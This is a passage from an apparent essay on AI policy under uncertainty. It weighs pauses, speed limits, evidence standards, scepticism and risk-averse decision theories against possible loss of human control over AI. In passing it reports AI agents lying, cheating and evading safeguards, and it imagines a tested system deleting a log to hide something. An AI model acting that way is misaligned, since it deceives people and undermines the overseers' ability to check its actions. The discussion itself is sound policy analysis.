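Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the right speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the company knows and however much it likes to gamble. The full proof is long, but the idea behind it is fairly simple:

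1. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It sets the cap at that speed.
2. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the result that the regulator would have chosen.
3. If the company goes slower, it must think caution is worth the lost gains. Society is more cautious than the company, so it benefits too.

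The outcome is therefore never worse than what the regulator would have achieved alone, and the company's private knowledge may improve it. No policy can guarantee an improvement, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't.

The second main result is that, of the policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. An alternative policy could combine the same cap with a tax that falls as the company approaches the cap. Once this policy was in force, the regulator could do better by flattening the tax, since a falling tax encourages the company to speed up. Companies that foresaw this change might alter their plans to influence it. A plain speed limit avoids this problem, which matters for governments that can't bind their successors.

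The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, not about AI itself. To work out the cap, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful and a value for each outcome. A regulator who believes in state A and one who believes in state C would calculate very different caps, and both could cite the theorem. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and stop any company that exceeds the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

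They are more definite about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They think the call now looks premature, because stronger systems have not done significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

The lack of harm is weak evidence on this question. In states B and C the catastrophe comes only once AI is capable enough, so the first few years could look much the same in all three states. The point about learning is better, since people could have predicted in 2023 that they would learn from building stronger systems. A supporter of the letter would answer that people could have learned more from the systems they already had, at less risk.

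### Delaying AI or delaying regulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may establish rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Both sides of the dispute can claim the option value of waiting. Those who want to delay AI say that governments can repeal a law but can't recall a system that has escaped human control. Those who want to delay regulation say that governments can regulate later with better information, while a bad law may survive for decades because companies and officials have adapted to it. To judge between them, we need to know which mistake is easier to reverse and which delay would let people learn more.

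A government that delays regulation while companies keep building has in effect launched the technology. In the earlier example, its position has an expected value of 72 points only if it can still stop a dangerous technology when the evidence arrives. Otherwise the evidence doesn't help, and the expected value is about zero. So the case for delaying regulation is strongest for harms that governments can correct afterward, such as those from a biased hiring tool.

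In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should base AI rules on evidence and use policy to produce more of it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness from large developers, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Governments would have to adopt several of these measures before the evidence about the worst risks was available, so the proposal does not amount to waiting.

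Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that policy should produce evidence, but warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) against demanding too much of it before acting. They make several points about where the evidence comes from:

- AI companies control much of the information about their systems and can choose what to publish.
- Researchers can measure some harms, such as biased answers, more easily than others, such as a gradual loss of public trust.
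- Harms with no precedent leave no record, so a strict standard of proof works against them even if they are likely.

Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies once called for more research to delay regulation. People who ask for evidence about AI may be sincere, and sometimes they are right to ask, but this history shows why governments shouldn't rely on companies to produce evidence when those companies benefit from its absence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 aims for policies that would help governments learn, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more to meet them.

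The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both support rules that make companies document and disclose what they know. Such rules cost little compared with a halt, governments can repeal them, and they provide information for later decisions. In the earlier example, improving the test so that it catches 50% of dangerous technologies instead of 15% is worth 28 points. Better reporting rules won't resolve the remaining disagreement, which is about how much evidence a government needs before it imposes costly restrictions.

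In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They recommend that governments act before the evidence is clear by concentrating on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. This would include strengthening defences against cyberattacks, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and funding research into risks. Most of these steps are useful whether AI turns out to be very dangerous or fairly ordinary.

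"AI as Normal Technology" opposes restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers. It argues that this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems, so that one failure could do widespread damage. On this view, if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make people less safe.

Resilience helps in state A, where people still face accidents and misuse, and it may help in state B by giving safety researchers more warning. It helps little in state C, because people can't recover from a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this outcome is so speculative that governments should plan mainly for others. Someone who gives C a 20% chance could accept nearly all of their proposals and still think them insufficient.

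### Whether a later pause would come too late

Waiting has option value only while governments can still act on what they learn. If they let AI development continue and plan to stop it when they see clear danger, they must still be able to stop it then. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this ability "capability restraint". He distinguishes it from progress in making AI safe and from the ability to evaluate the risk. A government might detect a danger and still be unable to stop development.

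*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the ability to monitor and limit AI development will shrink. Developers of the most advanced AI now need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could locate the chips and check how people use them. This becomes harder as the chips spread to more places and more companies learn to make them. Better training methods also let developers build a more capable system with the same number of chips, so a limit on computing power that is safe today may be too loose in a few years.

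The paper also warns that AI systems may start to do AI research themselves. If each system then helps to build a better one, progress could go from impressive to dangerous within months, while a treaty could take years to negotiate.

Competition from rivals further limits how long a pause could last. The paper estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. If these rough guesses are right, a late pause might be too short for the research it was meant to allow.

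The argument supports early preparation more strongly than an early halt. A government that is unsure about state C could start tracking chips and negotiating inspections now, and decide later whether to use them. In the earlier example, people who learn that a technology is dangerous but can't stop its launch expect −8 points, compared with 72 for people who can. The ability to stop is therefore worth up to 80 points, even though there is an 80% chance that they will never need it. But inspections may leak sensitive information, and the paper accepts that its agreement would open some paths to authoritarian control.

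People who expect no warning have less reason to wait. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects the answers to arrive too late. If that is right, waiting to learn how dangerous AI is resembles the version of the example in which the year reveals nothing, and people have to choose using the credences they already have. If they shared Irving's 50% credence that everyone dies, they would not launch. An optimist who also expected no warning would launch at once. So the claim that evidence will come too late favours caution only if people already think the risk is high.

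### Whether people could restart after a pause

If a pause became permanent, it would remove the option it was meant to protect. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks this is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters think, later generations will have good reason to return to it. Grace also asks why people today should trust their own judgement so much more than their successors'.

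The pseudonymous post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues against waiting. In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on steady improvement in computer chips and on a huge surge of investment, which continues partly because investors expect it to. If a pause broke that expectation, the money might not come back, and progress would then depend only on the slow improvement in chips. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

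Lost momentum is a good reason to expect a slow restart, but not a permanent halt. If chips keep improving, the same training run gets cheaper each year, and eventually someone could afford it without a surge of investment. A permanent halt would need something more, such as a treaty that countries kept enforcing long after the original danger had passed. Laws and institutions sometimes outlive their purpose, so Grace's confidence may be too high, but lost momentum alone seems more likely to delay advanced AI by years or decades than to prevent it forever.

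In the option-value example, suppose the possible loss is 200 instead of 400, so that launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. If a pause has probability r of becoming permanent, waiting to learn is worth 72 × (1 − r), which is better than launching now as long as r is below about 44%. If the loss is 400, launching now is worth nothing, and waiting is better for any r below 100%. People who fear a permanent halt therefore need to show either that it is quite likely or that the danger from launching is fairly small.

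The design of a pause also affects how easily it ends. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause by a single company that would resume training if its rivals didn't follow. During the pause, staff would move to safety research and the company's products instead of losing their jobs. This would keep the team together and limit the company's losses if the attempt failed. Reassigning staff would do less to protect a worldwide pause, because investors could still move their money elsewhere if every developer stopped for several years.

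## Suspending judgement while still having to act

Someone who finds the arguments about AI evenly balanced, and doesn't expect better evidence in time, could suspend judgement, believing neither that AI is safe nor that it is dangerous. That leaves open what to do. A walker who can't tell whether a frozen pond will hold can still walk round it. Governments rarely have such an easy alternative, because some policy on AI stays in force while ministers decide.

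### How the ancient sceptics managed to act

The Pyrrhonists, a school of ancient Greek sceptics, suspended judgement on every theoretical question they considered. Most of what we know about them comes from Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that suspending judgement takes more than having no opinion. Someone who has never heard of AI has no opinion on whether it is safe, but hasn't suspended judgement. A Pyrrhonist looks for arguments on both sides, finds them equally convincing, and keeps investigating.

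Opponents objected that nobody could live this way. Even eating, or leaving a room without walking into a wall, seems to require beliefs, as the same encyclopedia's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) notes. A sceptic who did nothing would starve, and one who acted would seem to have given up scepticism. Sextus replied that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of how sceptics live, according to Grgić (2016), in *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*. They follow four everyday guides without arguing for any of them:

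- their natural ability to perceive and think
- feelings such as hunger and thirst
- the customs and laws they grew up with
- the skills they have learned.

A sceptic eats because of hunger, and a sceptical apprentice builds a table the way the master does, without a theory of why the joints hold. Scholars disagree about whether such people have beliefs. Michael Frede thought they could have ordinary ones, as long as they didn't reach them by weighing arguments. Jonathan Barnes thought they had none, so a sceptic drives on the right because that is the custom, without believing that it is.

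On either reading, people can act while suspending judgement. DiGiovanni similarly lets people fall back on rules such as honesty when they can't assess an act's distant effects. But the four guides don't help much with AI. Hunger leads people to eat, but no comparable feeling leads them to set up a licensing system. Engineers can build a product, and lawyers can draft a ban on it, by following their training without a view on whether it is safe. Only custom clearly selects a row in the running table, and that row is whatever the law already allows. Following custom may be sensible when people have tested it over centuries, but nobody has customs for living with machines more capable than humans.

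Another group of ancient sceptics, in the Academy that Plato founded, said they acted on what seemed plausible. This approach would be more useful to a minister, but judging one policy more plausible than another means going back to weighing the evidence, and the resulting judgement looks much like a credence.

### Clifford's shipowner and James's reply

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner suspects that it needs expensive repairs, but talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many storms it has survived. The ship sinks and everyone drowns. Clifford held the owner responsible because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. The owner would have been just as guilty, Clifford argued, if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concluded that it is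 always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

Clifford also condemned people who protect a belief by avoiding books that might challenge it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he actively resisted thinking about the subject because he feared facing unwelcome moral responsibilities. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in the same way and carried on eating meat. Gowers has since read the arguments about AI risk and remains very uncertain. Only uncertainty that remains after examining the arguments counts as suspending judgement in the Pyrrhonist sense, although uncertainty that comes from avoiding them can look the same from outside.

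Clifford's rule against believing things on insufficient evidence applies only to belief. He thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak for belief, partly because acting produces more evidence. The shipowner in his example didn't have to believe that the ship was unsafe before having it inspected.

The philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people who follow Clifford avoid errors but also miss truths. James allowed people to believe beyond the evidence when the evidence can't settle the question and the choice between two beliefs is:

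- live, meaning that both are real possibilities for the person choosing
- forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing
- momentous, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the choice is hard to reverse.

AI policy is momentous if extinction is a possible outcome, since nobody could undo it. It is live for many people, though not for someone who regards state C as science fiction. It is also forced, since some row of the table is always in effect. But the *belief* isn't forced. A minister can order safety tests without believing in A, B or C. James was mainly defending religious faith, where he thought that people who withhold belief lose its benefits as surely as those who disbelieve, whereas people can benefit from safe AI without believing in it.

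James also pointed out that some beliefs help to make themselves true. Someone who trusts that a stranger will like them may act more warmly and so be liked. The same could happen with a treaty, because two governments that trust each other to keep a pause are more likely to keep it. James's point therefore gives some support to optimism about cooperation. It gives none to optimism about the technology, because the columns of the running table describe technical facts that belief can't change.

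### Why an adviser can't simply report the facts

A minister can suspend judgement in private, but a scientist advising the minister has to write something down. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that accepting a hypothesis always involves a judgement about what matters. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should be much more confident that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

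Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they detonated the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wanted to know why they had found that probability high enough, and whether anyone had put the question in those terms.

Suppose an adviser has ruled out state C and must report whether AI is safe by default. The government will choose Proceed if the adviser reports "safe" and Slow if the adviser reports "not shown to be safe". A mistaken "safe" loses 70 points in state B, and a needless warning loses 20 in state A. On these values, the adviser should report "safe" only if the chance of B is below 20 ÷ (20 + 70), or about 22%. If a needless warning lost only 5 points, the limit would be about 7%. Two advisers who agreed that the chance of B was 15% could therefore write opposite reports because they disagreed about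 the loss from needless delay.

The adviser could respond by reporting the 15% and letting the minister decide. Rudner objected that "the probability is 15%" is itself a hypothesis, and the adviser must judge whether there is good enough reason to accept it. His objection seems hasty, since people can use a rough probability without accepting it as true, and a small error in it may do little harm.

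Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices scientists make before they calculate any probability. In research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, and leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. Similarly, if an AI system deletes a log file during a test, the tester must judge whether it made a mistake or was hiding something.

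Douglas didn't think that values could replace evidence, so wanting AI to be safe doesn't justify an adviser in reporting that it is. Advisers can also publish the doubtful cases and their reasons for each decision, so that people with other priorities can redo the count. But they can't avoid the problem by writing "inconclusive", because that leaves the current rules in force.

### Who gains from the default

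When officials suspend judgement, the existing rules determine who benefits. If companies may build without permission, developers and investors gain, and so do patients if AI leads to new treatments, but everyone is exposed to the danger, including people who never use the technology. If companies need a licence, people are safer from the new systems, but some patients wait longer for a cure and companies that already hold licences face less competition. Each group has a reason to recommend more study when the existing rules suit it.

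People may also favour a default merely because it is familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered everyone six combinations of reliability and price, one of which they labelled as the customer's current service. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep the less reliable service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

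Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this kind of attachment. When people say that changing some quantity would make things worse, we can ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it. Few levels are, so without an explanation we have reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

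Bostrom and Ord used the test to defend the genetic enhancement of intelligence, but it also applies to the speed of AI development. A minister might oppose both slowing AI down and subsidising it to speed it up. Yet the present speed results from chip supply, investor mood and competition between companies, none of which is designed to produce the best speed for humanity. The minister could still pass the test by showing that changing the speed would be too disruptive, as adopting the metric system might be for the United States, or that the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. The test doesn't apply to someone who wants AI to slow down and strongly opposes speeding it up, since that person doesn't claim that the present speed is best.

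A second version, the double reversal test, accounts for the harm that change itself can cause. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent gene therapy to cancel the effect. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave them more intelligent than before. Almost nobody would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that the therapy would have been worthwhile without the poison.

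In an AI example, a new training method is about to double the speed of progress, and the minister supports a permanent tax on computing power to hold it at today's level. Later the method stops helping, so progress will fall below today's speed unless the government repeals the tax. A minister who would keep the tax has a strong reason to favour slowing down now. One who would repeal it lacks that reason, but should still explain why today's speed is best. The test can also check whether the minister should favour speeding up, using a chip shortage that slows progress and a subsidy that offsets it, so it doesn't favour either side. It compares only consequences, and leaves out things like rights and promises.

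### Experiments on inaction, delay and unknown odds

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to equal or smaller harm caused by acting. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Anyone who cared only about a child's chance of survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 per 10,000. Most people set a limit well below 9, and those who showed this reluctance accepted about 5 on average.

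Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb objected in 2003 to the way such studies asked the question, and found little sign of the bias in their own studies. In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman combined results from 21 samples and found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger when people judged how blameworthy someone was than when they made decisions themselves. This bias could pull regulators towards letting companies build AI and companies towards not building it, because that is what doing nothing means for each.

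In a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, students imagined that they had just taken an exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, turn it down, or pay $5 to hold the price until they knew their result. Of those told they had passed, 54% bought the holiday, as did 57% of those told they had failed. When the result was unknown, only 32% bought it and 61% paid to wait. Many of them seem to have paid for information that would not have changed their choice. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the study with 890 people in 2021 and found a slightly stronger effect, 0.30 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not reproduce a related result about gambling. An official who would require safety tests regardless of what is in the next report is in a similar position to the students, and has no reason to wait for it.

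The third tendency is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky (1995) offered students a hypothetical $100 prize for guessing the colour of a ball drawn from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held an unknown mixture. Students who considered both bags would pay an average of $24.34 to play with the first and $14.85 to play with the second. Students who considered only one bag would pay about the same for either, $17.94 for the first and $18.42 for the second. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin later found that the gap shrank but did not disappear when people considered only one option. In a 2015 review, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found that people often prefer unknown odds when a loss is fairly likely or a gain is unlikely.

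These experiments mostly asked people about imaginary choices with little or nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave. They also can't show which choice is right. A parent might reasonably feel more responsible for a death caused by a vaccine than for one caused by flu, and someone who uses maximin expected value will prefer known odds on principle. A policy can also be sound even if some people support it out of habit.

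### Irving's case for acting while the debates stay open

Irving's essay, which TIME published in October 2026, argues that people can't wait for the main disputes about AI to end. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people do in the next two to ten years will determine whether humanity survives superintelligence.
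2. Several of the most basic debates about AI are unresolved, and will probably stay so until it is too late to change course.
3. People must therefore act despite the uncertainty, and the time to pause AI development is now.

In an interview that August with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Irving suggested that a week before someone trains superintelligence, people may still be arguing about how soon it will arrive. AI has already advanced a long way without ending such arguments, which gives this suggestion some support.

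The first two steps are a strong objection to waiting for agreement, because if agreement doesn't come in time, the default becomes the policy. But an optimist could accept both steps and still prefer fast development, so the case for a pause also depends on Irving's 50% estimate. He claims no precision for it and offers it as a sign of how much remains unresolved, but a person who has suspended judgement doesn't have a credence of 50%. Assigning 50% to an open question assumes that both answers are equally likely, an assumption Sunstein called arbitrary.

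One of Irving's specific reasons for worry is that companies learn from systems that people can still supervise, and nobody has data from systems beyond that point. At DeepMind, his team trained a model called Sparrow to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When they later trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was far weaker than current models, which may apply their training better in new situations, but Irving thinks companies rely too heavily on that possibility.

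Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who shares the concern about extinction, is more hopeful that scientists will agree in time. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, accepts that science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. Cotra would keep science's strict standards for policy in general, because looser ones seem more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI rules. But she thinks strict standards could get people killed when applied to AI, which changes faster than researchers can study it. For example, one trial found that early 2025 AI tools slowed programmers down, but when researchers tried to test late 2025 tools, some participants dropped out because they did not want to risk having to work without AI.

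Even so, Cotra sees a chance of enough agreement to support serious technical standards. Researchers already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards, and faster progress gives them more to study. So Irving's second step may hold for only some debates. Scientists could well agree on how often present systems deceive people while disagreeing about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

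### The case for modest and reversible measures

The best reply to Irving is that, although governments must act now, unresolved disagreement is a reason to choose modest and reversible measures. If no side can show that it is right, none should impose a huge sacrifice on the others based on its own estimate. A reversible policy also limits the damage if the side that won the argument turns out to be wrong.

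Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He did so because he didn't know how worried to be and the stakes were high. If mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, he notes, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, makes a similar case for research into how AI systems work internally. If the risk is high, such research could help people notice danger in time, and if the risk is low, it could help them start to find that out. Henry thinks the odds should affect how much people spend on understanding AI, but not whether they try.

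The running table gives this some support. Suppose the default is Proceed, and a research programme has some chance of revealing the true state in time for the government to change course, with no risk of a false alarm. Running the programme makes the result one point worse in every state. When it succeeds, it saves 70 points in state B, where the government switches to Slow, and 30 in state C, where it switches to Halt. For the optimist with credences of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the programme is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20%. For the other two sets of credences used earlier, about 4% is enough. All three people would therefore support a programme with a one-in-four chance of success.

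Real research will give less clear results. Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks studying a model's inner workings can reveal dangerous aims but failing to find any "tells us little". Finding none might wrongly reassure a government that is in state C. Modest measures can also be too small. If the government only does research and finds nothing in time, its policy is still Proceed, which ends in catastrophe in both B and C.

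Modest steps are also not always the reversible ones. Letting anyone download a powerful model requires no sacrifice from its developer, but nobody can take back the copies. A six-month halt would be drastic for the companies involved, yet a government could lift it, even if some investors had left by then. Irving could argue that a pause is more reversible than carrying on, so anyone who relies on reversibility can't reject a pause just because it is a large step. But someone who has suspended judgement can't say whether a long halt is worth giving up 70 points in state A without first deciding how likely state A is.

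## Adopting an ethical framework

Choosing between Proceed, Slow and Halt requires more than knowing exactly how likely states A, B and C are. It also depends on whose gains and losses count, how much extra weight the worst outcomes deserve, and what risks people may impose on others without consent. People can use an ethical framework to answer these questions. The main candidates are consequentialism, rights-based views, contractualism and virtue ethics, and people who are unsure which is correct can try to combine them.

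### What facts and probabilities leave open

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 deaths on average and releasing the gas causes 10, so the expected-value rule favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to put almost all the danger on one person. Two managers could therefore agree on the probabilities and expected deaths but still disagree about what to do.

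People can disagree about AI in the same way. Bostrom's launch model counts only people alive now, while longtermists also count people who might live later. Consent matters too. Climbers don't need anyone's permission to risk only their own lives, but an AI company that risks a catastrophe also endangers people who have never heard of it.

### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, but they don't have to use the expected-value rule. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative for people who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about gaining good ones. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains how it works:

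1. Start with the act's worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least.
2. Add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight.
3. Find that weight by applying a "risk function", r, to the probability of getting at least that improvement.

For an act with three outcomes worth x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, the score is:

x₁ + r(p₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃) × (x₃ − x₂)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂, and p₃ is the probability of getting x₃. If r(p) = p, the score is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse, because squaring shrinks probabilities, and shrinks small ones by the largest proportion.

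Suppose someone has credences of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 in states A, B and C. Slow is certain to yield at least 5. It has a 95% chance of yielding at least 65 more, and a 75% chance of yielding another 10. If the risk function squares these probabilities, Slow scores 5 + 0.95² × 65 + 0.75² × 10 = 69.29. The table compares the acts under three risk functions.

| Risk function | Proceed | Slow | Halt | Best act |
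|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected value) | 75 | 74.25 | 30 | Proceed |
| p² | 56.25 | 69.29 | 30 | Slow |
| p²⁰ | 0.3 | 28.3 | 30 | Halt |

Proceed wins so narrowly under expected value that very slight risk aversion, a power of 1.05, puts Slow ahead. Halt overtakes Slow only at a power of about 19. As the power rises further, the rule approaches maximin.

Risk aversion of this kind differs from the curvature in Jones's models, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, illustrates the difference with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. One nature reserve will certainly show her 49 new species. Another will show her 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these are equally likely. The second reserve has a slightly higher expected value, but it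 seems reasonable for Sheila to prefer the first. On Buchak's theory, she should choose the first if her risk function gives a 50% chance a weight below 0.49.

Critics reply that such people can make choices that, taken together, are certain to leave them worse off. Suppose Sheila faces a similar choice the next day, except that the risky reserve now shows her 100 species only if the migration *has* started. Two safe choices give her 98 species in total, while two risky ones would give her exactly 100 whether or not it has started. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices, she will plan them together and take the risky pair. That works for one careful person, but separate ministries might each refuse gambles whose risks would have cancelled out.

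In another objection, *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) argues that someone who is indifferent between two options should not mind letting a coin decide. Under a rule that squares probabilities, a sure 25 points and a 50% chance of 100 both score 25, but a coin toss between them scores only 18.75. Someone who used this rule would pay to avoid the toss, which is hard to defend.

### When risk aversion counts against survival

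In the running table, catastrophe is the worst outcome, so risk aversion favours caution about AI. Pettigrew shows that risk aversion can also count against preventing extinction if some futures would be even worse. In his example, a donor can give to a Happy Future Fund, which tries to secure a long and happy future, or to a Quiet End Foundation, which works to end humanity painlessly. The fund's efforts might secure a long future without making it happy, so they also slightly raise the chance of a long and miserable one.

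The table below lists Pettigrew's inputs, which he calls very speculative. The last two columns show how a donation changes the probabilities, in chances per ten billion.

| Future | Value | Probability now | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | One in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Middling | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | One in a thousand | −6 | +6 |
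| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | One in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The Happy Future Fund has the highest expected value, because it adds three times as much to the chance of the best future as to the chance of the worst. If we square the probabilities, the extra chance of the worst future counts about double, while the extra chance of the best hardly counts, because that future is so unlikely to begin with. The Quiet End Foundation then scores highest and the Happy Future Fund lowest.

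The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure. If the long happy future had a probability above 60%, the same squared weights would favour the Happy Future Fund. People who think humanity will probably flourish if it survives can therefore be fairly risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction.

Pettigrew goes further and suggests that even people who enjoy risk should choose cautiously for others. He imagines eight hikers roped together on a dangerous mountain. The leader can't consult the group but knows that five would continue and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because people who might harm others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Since many future people will probably be risk-averse, everyone might then have to support the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew calls this plausible, though not definitive.

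Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject each part of the argument. They accept that many people will want the leader to turn back, but think a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent explains this more naturally than giving extra weight to cautious attitudes does. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without finding out how risk-averse the patient is. They conclude only that these intuitions give Pettigrew's principle little support, and don't claim that the duty exists.

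They also doubt that future people's attitudes to risk can guide present choices, because those choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a couple can either have a child now or wait and have a different child. The first child would be either very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be fairly satisfied, and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, the other choice would have better suited that child's attitude to risk. AI policy will similarly affect who exists in the future, and therefore which attitudes policymakers are supposed to respect.

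Finally, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a risk-averse person could work against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Even if Pettigrew's decision rule is correct, this is better than extinction because it makes misery less likely without giving up the happy futures. They add that few people would voluntarily give up having children, so attempts to end humanity would probably involve war or disaster and could lead to misery.

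### Rights and the problem of ordinary risks

On a rights-based view, people may not do certain things to others, such as killing one person to save two, even when the total benefit would be greater. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether an act violates someone's rights if it has only a small chance of causing them a harm that would. If it does, nobody may drive through a town, because every driver slightly raises other people's chance of dying.

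The natural-rights tradition has no principled way to set a probability below which risks are allowed, because it sets no lower limit on harm. Nozick noted that it treats even the theft of a penny as a violation of rights.

Hansson starts from a right not to have others put you at risk, and looks for the conditions that override it. He considers five possible conditions, each meant to fix a problem with the one before:

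- The risk brings a greater benefit to someone. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours to enrich people elsewhere.
- The risk brings a greater benefit to the person exposed to it. This would forbid strangers to drive near you, because their journeys do nothing for you.
- The person benefits from a system in which several people run the same risk. This allows traffic, but not more complicated exchanges. For example, you might live near a factory whose products you never use, while someone else lives near the one that supplies you.
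- The person benefits from the social system of risk-taking as a whole. This would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
- The person benefits from the system, and it is also equitable. Hansson settles on this condition.

For AI, Hansson's condition is much stricter than the expected-value rule. Supporters of fast development would have to show each person, including a farmer who never goes online, that the arrangement is fair and works to their advantage. Drivers impose similar risks on each other, but a few AI companies impose a risk on eight billion people who pose no comparable risk to them. That looks inequitable unless those people receive a substantial share of the benefits.

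Hansson's condition still depends on estimates, because whether the farmer gains from Proceed depends on how likely states B and C are. The condition also doesn't specify what counts as a fair share.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualism, most closely associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if people can justify it to everyone it affects. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. They would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as the dying person's.

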